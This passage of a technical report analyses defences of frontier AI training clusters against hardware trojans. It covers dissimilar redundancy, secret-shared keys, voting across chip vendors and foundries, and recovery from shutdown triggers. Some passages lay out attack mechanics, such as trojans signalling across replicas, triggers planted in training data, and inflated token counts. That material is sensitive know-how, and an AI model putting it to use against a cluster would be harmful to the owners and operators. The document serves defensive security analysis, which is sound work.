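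Each computer contains two physically separate channels with their own processors, memory, power supplies and software. The control channel calculates and sends the command, and the monitor channel repeats the calculation. If the two results differ by more than a threshold for long enough, relays cut the computer's outputs and the computer with the next highest priority takes over.

The threshold has to allow for sensor inaccuracy and small timing differences, or healthy computers would keep disconnecting themselves. It must also be tight enough that the aircraft can tolerate any error that stays below it. Airbus engineers work out how those undetectable errors would affect the aircraft's handling and structural loads. A laboratory comparing two vendors' accelerators would need a similar analysis for its own tolerance, and the accumulating errors described earlier would make that analysis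 much harder.

Traverse and colleagues say that the two channels within a computer have basically the same hardware design and differ in their software. A trojan in the processor could therefore make both channels wrong in the same way. Their outputs would then not differ enough to cross the threshold, so the other type of computer would get no signal to take over.

The second type of computer has still proved useful against accidental failures. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the rising temperature disabled both Thomson-CSF computers, apparently because of a component in that batch. Traverse and colleagues count this as one of two cases in service that justified having two types.

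Keeping the two types of computer different has become harder because there are fewer electronics suppliers. Two teams choosing parts independently are now more likely to choose the same ones, so Airbus has them agree on different components. Even then, the two types may differ only partly. *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers* (Yeh, 2016) lists Intel processors in both types on the A330 and A340, and notes that Airbus itself began making the computers after the A320. On the later A380, the two types use processors from different families. An AI laboratory has less control over such differences, because it can choose among only a few accelerators and cannot specify the parts inside them.

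### Programs that failed together

Duplicate hardware parts usually wear out at different times, but a design mistake exists in every copy from the start. Using several designs helps only if their mistakes differ. Software researchers tested this with N-version programming, a method from 1978 in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides the result.

For their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program from the same requirements, then ran every program on one million test inputs. If the programs had failed independently, they would very rarely have failed on the same input. According to the embedded-systems writer Jack Ganssle, many of them failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption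 of independence at the 99% confidence level, though they limited this conclusion to the problem they had tested.

A simple model shows why separate teams can fail together without copying from each other. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all possible programs that would fail on input *x*. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

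where *E* is the average over all inputs. The first term is the prediction from independence. The second is the variance of θ, which is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each hard input defeats 10% of programs, and that every program handles the rest correctly. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Independence predicts that two programs fail together on one input in a million, but the true figure is one in 10,000.

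Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Even without independence, a second program in the example above makes undetected failures ten times rarer, since both programs must fail, but independence would make them a thousand times rarer.

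No practical experiment could have established independence at the level aircraft need. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so even 1,000 systems running continuously would take more than a century to reach that total. NASA's Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify assuming independence in extremely reliable systems, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace the tests.

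The cost of writing extra versions has long been the main obstacle to N-version programming, but it has fallen. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to write many versions of a program. A laboratory could do the same for its checking software, though versions written by one model might well share mistakes.

In this model, if several chip designs contain a trojan with a rare trigger, θ is 1 at the trigger input but tiny on average. How often two suppliers' chips have failed together by accident is therefore little guide to how they would behave in an attack.

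### Splitting a key between suppliers

Traverse and colleagues remark that their protections against accidents are also valuable against malicious faults. This applies to corrupted results and failed chips, but redundancy makes leaks easier, because every lane or channel handles the same data and a thief needs to compromise only one of them.

Myst, the hardware security module described in *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017), avoids this by splitting the secret as well as the work. A hardware security module stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. Myst's design assumes that an attacker has put trojans in some of its chips, that these chips can work together, that the controller connecting them may be hostile too, and that nobody can tell the bad chips from the good ones. At least one chip in each group has to be honest.

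The idea is easiest to see with ordinary numbers. Suppose the secret is 42 and three chips hold 17, 80 and 45. The total is 142, and dropping the hundreds gives 42. Someone who knows two of the shares still has no idea what the secret is, because the third could make the total come out as anything. Myst does the equivalent with elliptic curves, a type of mathematics in which multiplying a fixed public point *G* by a number is easy and recovering the number is infeasible:

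1. Each chip picks a random share $x_i$ and computes the point $Y_i = x_i G$.
2. It sends the other chips a hash of $Y_i$, which commits it to that value.
3. Once all the hashes have arrived, the chips reveal their points and check them against the hashes.
4. The sum of the points is the public key *Y*. The matching private key is the sum of the shares, which no chip ever holds.

The hashes stop a hostile chip from choosing its point after seeing the others. Otherwise, it could generate its own key pair and submit the public key minus the other chips' points. The points would then add up to its own public key, for which it holds the private key.

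To encrypt a message *M*, a sender picks a random number *r* and sends $rG$ and $M + rY$. Each chip multiplies $rG$ by its own share of the key. The results add up to $rY$, and subtracting this from $M + rY$ recovers *M*. One honest chip's random share makes the whole key unpredictable, even if all the other chips have rigged random number generators. That kind of trojan would defeat ordinary link encryption without causing visible errors.

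Mavroudis and colleagues built a board with 120 smart-card chips connected by an FPGA. A decryption took about 119 milliseconds and a signature about 517. Going from one chip to ten added under 1% to the decryption time. Creating a key took roughly 90 milliseconds longer for each added chip. The board reached 315 decryptions or 77 signatures per second with its chips in 40 groups of three.

The small overhead refers to delay, and the hardware overhead is much larger. Working independently, the 120 chips could together have managed about 1,000 decryptions per second, so splitting the keys three ways reduces capacity by about two-thirds. That loss is acceptable for a device that handles keys.

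The design also trades off secrecy against availability. If any *k* of a group's *t* chips are enough to use the key, the group withstands *k* − 1 chips that leak and *t* − *k* chips that fail to work.

| Chips in the group | Chips needed to use the key | Leaking chips it withstands | Stopped chips it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

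The prototype required every chip in a group to take part, which is best for secrecy. Its 40 groups didn't protect it against deliberate sabotage, because each had the same mix of manufacturers, and a trojan from one manufacturer could stop all 40. Mavroudis and colleagues consider this acceptable because a chip that stops is easier to notice and replace than one that leaks.

Like the Rule of Two for encryptors, Myst depends on suppliers that an attacker cannot compromise together. The Myst paper lists several smart-card makers with their own factories, including NXP, STMicroelectronics, Samsung and Infineon. Smart cards suit the scheme because they don't need the most advanced manufacturing.

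### A trusted voter between processors and memory

Australia's armed forces have to buy commercial chips, and researchers at the country's Defence Science and Technology Organisation did not expect any test to rule out trojans. In *SAFER PATH* (2012), Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby therefore proposed running ordinary programs on processors that they assumed to contain active trojans.

A small trusted circuit sits between the processors and the memory. Three processors run the same program in step, and the circuit compares their requests every time they try to read or write memory. If at least two match, the request goes through. If all three differ, the circuit blocks the requests and resets the processors. A single processor cannot copy data to a different address or send it to an output on its own.

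The processors can still read the data, and a trojan might leak it by radio or some other indirect channel. SAFER PATH limits this by moving the program between groups of three processors as it runs, so that no processor handles more than a fragment. In a test on the step that expands a 128-bit AES key into the longer set of keys used for encryption, no processor held more than 32 bits of the expanded key at once.

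The prototype had 30 processors in ten groups on a single FPGA. Voting alone did not slow the program down, but moving the program between groups made the key expansion about 2.3 times slower. The trusted circuit, the part that needed careful inspection, used 1,096 of the FPGA's small logic tables, less than half the 2,516 used by one processor.

The researchers then forced processors to misbehave. The program continued correctly when one processor in a group of three was bad, and it also survived a processor being reset partway through. When two bad processors made the same false request, the circuit let it through. To defend against this, Beaumont and colleagues intended a real system to use processors that met one specification but came from independent designs and factories. The prototype did not test this defence, since all 30 of its processors had the same design. The researchers also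 left the memory chips outside the protection.

### What carries over to a training cluster

Tripling the hardware makes sense on an aircraft because the calculations are small. Yeh's list gives clock speeds of 66 to 98 megahertz for the A380's main flight-control processors. At one operation per cycle, they would be about ten million times slower than an accelerator performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Tripling such processors adds little to the price of an airliner, but doing the same for the example cluster would require another 200,000 accelerators.

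Aircraft outputs are also simpler to compare. A flight computer produces a few commands, and two computers that work correctly should produce nearly the same ones. The example cluster produces gradients for 500 billion weights at every step, and uncompromised chips from different vendors round them differently. SAFER PATH requires even closer agreement because its processors must request the same memory at the same moment, which two competing accelerators would be very unlikely to do.

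An aircraft needs enough copies of its computer to choose a command immediately when they disagree, because it cannot stop while engineers decide which one is right. A training run can pause and return to saved weights, so a laboratory can use the sampled re-runs and trusted referee described earlier instead of three full copies.

Secret sharing does not extend easily from keys to weights. Two suppliers' chips could each hold a random-looking share of a weight matrix, multiply the same input by their shares and add the results. But the next step in a neural network is usually nonlinear, so some chip has to receive the total. If rounding is ignored, a chip that receives the inputs and totals of a layer 8,192 numbers wide could compute the layer's weights from about 8,192 independent examples. Hiding the inputs as well would require much more computation and communication.

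These methods are better suited to the small devices around the accelerators. A laboratory could use a Myst-like module to sign the table of accelerators' public keys described earlier, so that no single supplier could forge an entry. At the prototype's speed, signing entries for all 100,000 accelerators would take about 22 minutes. The same module could protect the keys to saved copies of the weights. Decrypting one key for each accelerator would take just over five minutes, but any accelerator that received a key could still leak it.

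Voting on outputs could also help at the cluster's boundary, where a gateway could release a model's answer only when accelerators from two suppliers had independently produced the same text. A trojan in one supplier's chips could not then hide stolen weights in the choice of words, because the other supplier's chips would produce a different answer. Under the earlier cap of 10 kilobytes per second, the extra work would occupy only one or two accelerators. The two types of chip would have to give identical answers when neither was tampered with, and the protection could fail if one foundry made both.

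## Can one frontier training cluster mix accelerator, switch and foundry suppliers?

Dissimilar redundancy needs more than one supplier, and the largest AI laboratories already buy accelerators from several. But they appear to give each vendor's chips separate jobs, so one supplier's chips seldom check another's results.

### What the largest developers buy

According to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, Anthropic said in a public filing that it uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD. The company manages them "as a single, fungible pool", with software that sends each workload to the chips that handle it most productively. Spreading many jobs over several kinds of chip does not imply that any one training run uses more than one kind. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the computing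 bill for the first half of the year at $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development rather than serving customers.

OpenAI plans to start using its own chips later in 2026, and an unnamed source told Bloomberg that it also intends to buy Google's chips. In *Anthropic自研芯片落子*, 鲍 describes OpenAI's chip, Jalapeno, as an inference design developed with Broadcom, a large chip designer. Google DeepMind has long relied on Google's TPUs, and Meta is developing accelerators called MTIA. Some of the variety is therefore between training and inference chips.

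Patrick Moorhead, a chip industry analyst cited by Mint, said that switching between chip platforms is hardest for training and that only the biggest AI companies have the resources for it. No frontier developer appears to have published a training run that combined two vendors' accelerators. The public evidence on mixing comes from much smaller experiments.

### Four obstacles to mixing

The scale-up fabric normally connects only accelerators of the same make. NVIDIA's NVLink is proprietary. AMD favours open standards, and VentureBeat reports that AMD's Helios rack uses Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink) within the rack and Ultra Ethernet beyond it. An open fabric might one day let two vendors' accelerators share a rack, but vendors currently sell accelerators as complete servers, each containing a single make. Two vendors' chips therefore have to communicate over the scale-out network, which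 is much slower. Counting both directions, a GPU in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack has 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, while an 800-gigabit network card has about 0.2.

Communication software is the next difficulty. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's library, NCCL, and AMD's, RCCL, both run partly on the accelerator and use their own vendor's programming tools, so neither can exchange data with the other. Vendor-neutral libraries such as Gloo copy the data through the host's memory instead. In a test that sent 2 gigabytes, this took more than 3.8 times as long as copying within the accelerators' memory. All the vendors do support the same method for sending data between servers, RDMA.

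Each vendor also has its own compiler, the software that turns a training program into instructions for the chip. Compilers split up matrices differently, which contributes to the rounding differences described earlier. Number formats can differ too. In AMD's MI300 series, the same 8 bits of a floating-point number represent half the value they do on NVIDIA's chips, so software that moves such numbers between the two must rescale them. Wang and colleagues' comparison of accelerators gives some speeds in 32-bit arithmetic, one in 16-bit and one in 8-bit, which makes it hard to predict how two chips will perform side by side.

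Finally, the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole cluster when all the replicas have to finish a step together. Suppose half the chips in the example cluster run at 82% of the others' speed. The cluster has 91% of the capacity of one with only fast chips, but if every chip gets the same amount of work, it runs at 82%, wasting about a tenth of its capacity. The owner can recover most of that by giving the slower chips less data or fewer layers of the model.

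### Results from joint training

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion weights on one server of eight NVIDIA H200s and one of eight AMD MI325Xs. They split each model by layers (pipeline parallelism), so one vendor's GPUs computed the first layers and sent the activations to the other vendor's GPUs, which computed the rest. To balance the load, they gave the AMD GPUs 15 of 32 layers in one model and 12 of 28 in the other.

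Wang and colleagues built HetCCL, a library that lets accelerators from several vendors average their gradients. It works in three stages:

1. Within each vendor's group, the accelerators add up their gradients using the vendor's own library.
2. The groups exchange their partial sums over the network. A receiving accelerator does not add the incoming numbers itself. It sits beside another accelerator that holds the matching local sum, and the vendor's library adds the two as if both had come from its own chips.
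3. Each group distributes the finished total among its members.

| Test | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 8-billion-weight model | 8 NVIDIA and 8 AMD GPUs | 98.2% of the throughput of 8 NVIDIA GPUs alone |
| Hu and colleagues, 7-billion-weight model | 8 NVIDIA and 8 AMD GPUs | 94.4% of the throughput of 8 NVIDIA GPUs alone |
| Wang and colleagues, 8-billion-weight model | One NVIDIA server and one from another vendor | Steps took 7.6% longer than on two NVIDIA servers |
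| Wang and colleagues, same model | Eight servers, half of them NVIDIA | Up to about 2.4 times the throughput of two NVIDIA servers |

The first two results make sense only as throughput per GPU, since the mixed job used 16 GPUs and the baseline used eight. The last result is less encouraging because four times as many servers produced at most 2.4 times the throughput. Both teams used models tens of times smaller than the example model, and neither tried more than eight servers, so their results are weak evidence about clusters of 100,000 accelerators.

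HetCCL's averaging reached at most 70.8% of the bandwidth of the slower vendor's own library. Most of this loss seems to come from HetCCL's method rather than from mixing vendors, because the same method reached only 59.1% of NCCL's bandwidth on four servers that were all from NVIDIA. The loss would matter little if the owner mixed vendors only between replicas. In the example cluster, averaging takes about 20 milliseconds per step at 800 gigabits per second. Running at 59% of that speed would add 14 milliseconds, or 0.7% of a two-second step.

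The larger burden is engineering work. HetCCL contains more than 30,000 lines of code. Hu and colleagues report that training often hung during development and needed extensive debugging, even though the two vendors' libraries look similar to a programmer. Anthropic said its flexibility "took years and significant investment to build".

Mixing suppliers also conflicts with encryption. Both teams got their best speeds by moving data directly between network cards and GPU memory, which NVIDIA's confidential computing mode currently blocks. HetCCL was 17 to 19 times faster than Gloo, which sends data through the host CPUs, so an owner of today's NVIDIA systems may have to choose between fast mixing and confidential computing.

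### Four ways to combine suppliers

Mixing network chips around uniform accelerators is the easiest arrangement, because switches and network cards from different vendors already work together over Ethernet. The layout determines whether mixing protects the weights. Suppose two suppliers each provide half of the network cards. If the cards are split by replica, with one supplier's serving replicas 1 to 50 and the other's serving replicas 51 to 100, each supplier's cards carry the whole model at every all-gather. If they are split by position, with one supplier's serving positions 1 to 500 in every replica and the other's serving the rest, each supplier's cards carry the updated weights for only half of the model. The same applies to switches if the traffic for each half stays on its own switches. Mixing network chips does not help against a trojan in the accelerators.

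**Separate single-vendor groups.** DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets groups of accelerators train mostly on their own. Every group, or learner, starts from the same weights θ and takes *H* training steps on its own data. The changes are then averaged across the *M* learners:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta - \theta_m\right)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is learner *m*'s weights after local training. DiLoCo treats Δ as a gradient to update the shared weights. Accelerators from different vendors never have to work together within a step, so each group can use its vendor's fabric, library and compiler.

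*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) lets learners train without staying in step. Its method divides the weights into 24 fragments and exchanges one per step with a central synchroniser that runs on ordinary CPUs. In the example cluster, each group would send about 42 gigabytes per step instead of a terabyte of gradients. With two-second steps, that is about 21 gigabytes per second, roughly a fifth of what one 800-gigabit card can carry.

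They also tested the method on two types of TPU, with a model of 2 billion weights. The slowest of the eight learners trailed the fastest by 18%, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation in speed. When the synchroniser waited for all eight learners, the cluster did useful work 84% of the time. When it accepted updates from whichever learner was ready, the figure rose to 100%, but the model's average score on vision tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short waiting period raised the score to 37.0 and kept the hardware fully busy. Both types of chip came from Google, so the experiment did not test different vendors' compilers and arithmetic. In other experiments, each using one type of chip, the method matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights.

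For an owner who distrusts the accelerators, the synchroniser is a convenient place to check the updates. It does only simple arithmetic, and its CPUs could come from a different factory, since Intel still makes many server CPUs itself. But the published version assumes honest learners:

- It weights each update using the number of tokens that the learner reports having processed. By that formula, a learner that claimed twice its real number would get four times its proper weight. With eight equal learners, its share of the update would rise from 12.5% to about 36%. The servers that supply the training data could count the tokens instead.
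- It can proceed with an update from a single learner, in which case there is nothing to compare that update with.
- A learner that returns after a long failure copies its state from another learner, which could pass on altered weights. The owner could make it copy from the synchroniser.

One vendor's accelerators can do all the training while a small group from a second vendor only checks it, by repeating a random sample of the work. If the second vendor's chips had the same memory and speed as the first's, a group of 1,000 could repeat 1% of the example cluster's gradients, and the sampling formula given earlier would apply. The checkers would not need to join the cluster's fabric or its averaging. They could load each saved copy of the weights and repeat one replica's calculation for the next step. The owner should save at random times, because a trojan that recognised the saves could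 behave correctly just afterwards.

The training program has to run on both vendors' chips, but a laboratory that already moves workloads between several chip families has done much of the porting. Comparisons between the two vendors' results must still tolerate rounding differences, which leaves room for small, deliberate errors.

Two vendors' chips can share a training step in two ways, one that limits weight theft and one that limits sabotage. If the owner splits the model by layers, as Hu and colleagues did, each vendor's accelerators hold only about half of the weights, so a thief who controls one vendor gets only that half. But every replica then depends on both vendors, so a trojan in either vendor's chips can corrupt every gradient. If the owner instead gives each vendor whole replicas, a trojan in one vendor's chips directly corrupts only that vendor's gradients, but each vendor's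 chips hold the whole model.

| Arrangement | Weights that one hostile supplier could read | Protection against corrupted results | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed network chips, split by position | Half, if only its network chips are hostile | None against hostile accelerators | Two sets of drivers and firmware to test |
| Single-vendor groups with DiLoCo | All of them | Keeps each supplier's update separate, so the owner can compare them | Unproven across vendors and above 9 billion weights |
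| Second supplier re-checks samples | All of them | Exposes most large or frequent errors | About 1% more accelerators and a port of the training code |
| Full mixing by layers | About half | Worse than one supplier, since either can corrupt every replica | 2% to 6% of throughput in small tests |
| Full mixing by replica | All of them | Limits the direct damage to one supplier's gradients | 7.6% longer steps in one small test, plus a new communication library |

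Adding suppliers can make leaks more likely. If two suppliers each have an independent 1% chance of being compromised, and both suppliers' chips hold the full model, the chance that at least one can leak it is 1.99%. Checking samples on a second supplier's chips looks like the best value for an owner mainly worried about corrupted results. If the main worry is theft, the cap on outbound data matters more than any mixture of accelerators.

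### Different brands from one foundry

Two brands often share a foundry, so they are not always the independent suppliers that every arrangement above assumes. The table below lists the manufacturers that the companies' public statements and trade reports point to. TSMC is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, the largest foundry, and packaging is the step that joins the processor to its memory. The entry for the one planned chip comes from a trade report by Martindale (2026), *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*.

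| Chips | Foundry | Packager | High-bandwidth memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | TSMC | Mainly TSMC | SK hynix, Micron and Samsung |
| AMD MI350 GPUs | TSMC | Mainly TSMC | Samsung and Micron |
| Google TPUs | TSMC | Mainly TSMC | One or more of the same three |
| Amazon Trainium | TSMC | Mainly TSMC | One or more of the same three |
| NVIDIA and Broadcom switches | TSMC | Varies | Usually none |
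| Anthropic's planned inference chip | Samsung, as Martindale reports | Not public | Not public |

Anthropic's four accelerator families therefore come from four brands but a single foundry. A laboratory that trained on NVIDIA's chips and re-checked samples on Google's would be well protected against a dishonest engineer at NVIDIA, but much less so against an attacker inside TSMC. That attacker could attack both chips, but would have to alter each product's masks separately and make two very different designs produce matching errors.

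Suppliers overlap beyond the foundry. 鲍 reports that Broadcom develops and supplies Google's TPUs and has committed to supplying network components for Google's AI racks until 2031. A cluster that paired TPUs with Broadcom switches would depend on Broadcom for both, and adding OpenAI's Jalapeno would create a third dependence on it. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory outside China, and that memory holds the weights in plaintext. Memory is also becoming less independent of the foundry, because SK hynix has TSMC make the logic chip at the bottom of its newest memory stacks.

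The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lists "supply base diversity where feasible" among its supply-chain measures. To guard against a compromised foundry, the cluster's owner would have to diversify foundries as well as chip brands. For accelerators near the leading edge, the choice outside China is mostly among TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and TSMC makes most of the chips that laboratories train on.

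A planned inference chip from Samsung, though not intended for training, could re-run the forward pass of a sampled training step, which would expose wrong activations, or check a finished model's answers at the gateway. It might lack the memory or number formats for the backward pass, and then it could not check the gradients.

### Why outvoting takes three independent suppliers

When chips from two suppliers give different results, the owner cannot tell which is wrong. The Boeing 777 has the same problem when one of its three radio altimeters has failed and the other two disagree. A third supplier lets the owner accept the majority result. The trusted referee described earlier could replace the third supplier only if the two vendors' accelerators produced bit-identical results, which they rarely do.

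The vote also has to give each supplier equal weight. Suppose a laboratory ran 100 replicas and bought 60% of its accelerators from one vendor, 25% from a second and 15% from a third. A trojan in the first vendor's chips would control 60 of the replicas, and therefore the median of all their gradients. The laboratory could instead average the gradients within each vendor's group and take the median of the three averages. HetCCL already computes a separate sum for each vendor before combining them. But with ordinary summing inside each group, one bad chip can corrupt its group's average, so two bad chips from different suppliers would be enough to control the median. The laboratory would also need a robust aggregation rule inside each group.

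The suppliers' independence matters as much as their number. As an illustration, suppose that each supplier has a 1% chance of being compromised for reasons of its own, and each foundry has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, which would affect all the chips it makes. The vote can go wrong when at least two of the three suppliers' chips are compromised.

| Suppliers | Chance that the bad chips decide the result |
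|---|---|
| One supplier, no vote | 1.5% |
| Three suppliers, all using one foundry | 0.53% |
| Three suppliers, two of them sharing a foundry | 0.54% |
| Three suppliers, each with its own foundry | 0.07% |

If three chip suppliers share a foundry, moving one of them to a second foundry does not stop a malicious shared foundry from winning the vote, because it still controls two of the three votes. The owner would then blame the only honest supplier and might remove its chips. The move still has some value, because it turns an undetectable corruption into a visible disagreement. An owner with this arrangement should investigate any disagreement rather than let the majority settle it automatically.

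### One design made at two foundries

Another way to get foundry variety is to have two foundries make versions of the same chip. Tesla chief executive Elon Musk said in late 2025 that TSMC and Samsung would both make the company's AI5 chip, in slightly different versions because the two foundries turn designs into physical form differently. He said the goal was for Tesla's software to work identically on both versions.

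An owner could give both versions the same work and compare the results. If the designers kept the arithmetic circuits logically identical and fixed the order of operations, the two chips should agree bit for bit, so the comparison would not need the tolerance for rounding differences that two vendors' accelerators require. An error that recurred across one foundry's chips but not the other's would then be hard to explain as a rounding difference, though it could still be a manufacturing fault that affected a whole batch.

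Comparing chips of one design from two foundries can expose a trojan that somebody added at one factory, while comparing two brands from the same foundry can expose a trojan that somebody added to one company's design. A trojan in AI5's original design, or in a circuit block that Tesla licensed, would appear in both foundries' versions and pass the comparison.

As with the other tests, the comparison would miss a trojan whose trigger never occurred while it ran. The Samsung version could serve as a reference for what the TSMC version computes, but it would help little with side-channel tests, because the two factories' transistors and wiring differ, and so would the chips' normal power consumption and timing.

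Tesla appears to have used two foundries mainly for supply reasons, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two versions to look for tampering. AI5 is also primarily an inference chip for cars and robots. Making a leading training accelerator at two foundries would mean paying for a second physical design and set of masks, and the owner would need a second foundry that could match the first one's speed and efficiency. A vendor could reduce the expense by making only a small batch at the second foundry. For the example cluster, it could be as small as the checking group of 1,000 chips described above.

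## What limits the damage if a supplier's chips are switched off?

Buying chips from several suppliers can also protect a cluster against an attacker who only wants to shut it down. Such an attacker needs only to trigger a disabling payload in enough chips. The owner can try to keep the trigger from firing, and can arrange the cluster to recover quickly if it does.

### Four ways to trigger a shutdown

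| Trigger | How it could work | Main defences | Does cutting outside connections help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter or date | The chip counts clock cycles or gets the date from its server | Clock tests on sample chips, staggered start dates, regular restarts | No |
| Pattern in the data | A rare sequence appears in the training data | Secretly renumbering the data, spare chips held offline | No |
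| Network message | A packet with special contents reaches the chip | No outside connection, packet checks by another supplier's chip | Yes, against outsiders |
| Missing licence renewal | The chip stops unless it receives a signed approval in time | Licences that outlast the run, isolation tests on sample chips | No, it can cause the shutdown |

An attacker outside an air-gapped cluster cannot send it a network message, but a hostile network switch inside the cluster could. Authenticated encryption blocks such a message only if an untampered chip checks the authentication tags. A tampered accelerator that checks its own packets could react to the message before discarding it. If a network card from another supplier checked the tags first, the card would discard the message before it reached the accelerator.

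Isolating a cluster can block a remote shutdown command, but it can also cause a shutdown if the chips need licence renewals. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes "offline licensing". Each chip needs a licence that runs down as the chip calculates, and the chip slows or turns off when the licence is used up. A trojan that secretly worked this way would shut down a cluster that its owner had isolated for safety. The owner could look for one by running a few sample chips in isolation for longer than the planned training run. A few are enough if every copy of the design has the trojan.

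No network defence can block an internal counter. The 56-bit counter described earlier takes about 14 months to fill, and running a sample chip 10% faster would give only about five weeks' warning. If the counter resets when the chip loses power, regular power-cycling would keep it from ever filling. Power-cycling one replica a day in the example cluster would limit every counter to 100 days of counting. If each restart took an hour and the other replicas kept working, this would use about 0.04% of the cluster's capacity.

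A counter that recorded its progress in permanent fuses on the chip would survive restarts. The owner could get several months' warning by starting a pilot group of chips that much earlier than the rest, since those chips should fail first. Starting the other replicas a day apart would spread out their failures.

A date trigger is easier to test for. Accelerators usually get the date from the server, so the owner can set the date forward for a few sample chips and see whether they stop working. The owner could also give the whole cluster a false date.

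Even an air-gapped cluster has to take in training data, so an attacker could publish a web page containing the trigger and wait for the laboratory to collect it. The accelerators receive text as token numbers. If the owner secretly shuffled the numbering, a trigger that relied on an exact sequence of numbers would fail, but one based on the pattern in which tokens repeat would still work.

A shutdown pattern in a web page would at first reach only the replica whose batch contained it. Tampered accelerators could then signal each other by changing the last digits of the numbers they send, and encryption would not prevent this because they hold the keys. In one all-gather, the first accelerator could alert the 99 accelerators at the same position in other replicas, and each of those could alert the rest of its replica during the next step. The whole cluster could therefore stop within a few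 steps.

### How a few stopped chips delay the rest

Because the replicas average their gradients together, one stopped accelerator halts the whole cluster until the software regroups the others. If 100 of the 100,000 accelerators stopped at random positions, about 63% of the replicas would lose at least one. The software could regroup the 99,900 that still worked into 99 complete replicas.

The other replicas still hold the failed chip's share of the weights, but they may not have its running averages of past gradients, which most training software keeps for every weight. In the example cluster, each accelerator updates its own 10-megabyte slice of the weights, so it may have the only copy of the averages for that slice. If that copy is lost, the owner has to go back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the averages. With two averages per weight at 4 bytes each, a checkpoint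 of the example model would take up about 5 terabytes.

Suppose the owner saves a checkpoint every *T* minutes, a restart takes *R* minutes, and a chip stops every *M* minutes. On average, each stoppage wastes half a checkpoint interval plus the restart, so the share of time lost is

$$L = \frac{T/2 + R}{M}$$

With a checkpoint every 10 minutes and a 15-minute restart, an attacker who stopped one chip an hour would waste a third of the cluster's time. Over a 90-day run, that would take 2,160 chips, about 2% of the total. Saving a checkpoint every 2 minutes would only reduce the wasted time from 33% to 27%, because most of the delay comes from the restart. If the same 2,160 chips all stopped at once, the owner would lose about 20 minutes and 2% of the cluster's capacity.

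It would be better to let the other 99 replicas continue during the repair. This requires a second copy of the running averages, which the duplicate weight updates suggested earlier for catching wrong results would provide. If one replica were missing for 15 minutes every hour, the cluster would lose only 0.25% of its capacity.

### One supplier compared with a 60/40 split

Checkpoints help much less when a supplier's chips all stop for good. Suppose the chips stop halfway through a 90-day run on the example cluster, and replacements of the same speed start to arrive from another supplier six months later, at a steady 10,000 a month. A recent checkpoint limits the lost work to ten minutes, but the owner still needs chips to finish the run.

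If one supplier made all the chips, new chips would have to do the remaining 45 days of work, which equals 150,000 chip-months. After *t* months of deliveries, they would have done 5,000*t*² chip-months, so the run would finish after about 5.5 months of deliveries, or about 11.5 months after the attack.

| Situation | Chips still working | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100,000 | 45 days |
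| 60/40 split, smaller supplier's chips stop | 60,000 | 75 days |
| 60/40 split, larger supplier's chips stop | 40,000 | About 113 days |
| One supplier, with 10,000 spare chips from another | 10,000 | About 281 days |
| One supplier, no spares | 0 | About 344 days |

In both 60/40 cases, the run finishes before the first replacements arrive. The table is for a cluster where each supplier's chips fill whole replicas and either supplier's chips can load the checkpoint. If every replica used both suppliers' chips, switching off either supplier's chips would stop all 100 replicas. The owner could then regroup the working chips only if the software could run every part of the model on them.

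Network cards create a similar problem. Splitting two suppliers' cards by position limits how much of the model each supplier could steal, but if one supplier's cards failed, every replica would lose its connection to half its accelerators. The owner would have to rebuild 50 replicas from the accelerators still connected.

A cluster that uses two chip suppliers instead of one is more likely to lose some of its chips but much less likely to lose all of them, unless one foundry made both suppliers' chips.

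Spare chips from the original supplier would also help against some triggers if they had been kept switched off and disconnected. Their cycle counters would not have advanced, and they would have missed any one-time network message. They would not help against a date trigger or a data pattern that the owner had not removed.

### Disclosed licences and hidden trojans

A licence and a trojan can stop a chip in the same way, but a customer who knows about a licence can test what happens when it expires and negotiate who controls renewals. CNAS notes that some firms already sell operating licences that let the seller deactivate certain chip features remotely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses openly proposed mechanisms, including licences that a chip needs to operate and "geolocking" chips in prohibited places.

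A disclosed shutdown feature can still be dangerous. Someone who stole the key that signs license renewals could withhold them or, depending on the design, shut chips down. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that security mechanisms required by law could give attackers a way to disable chips in hospitals or critical infrastructure. An attacker at the foundry could also connect a hidden trigger to the vendor's shutdown circuit, which would make the trojan smaller.

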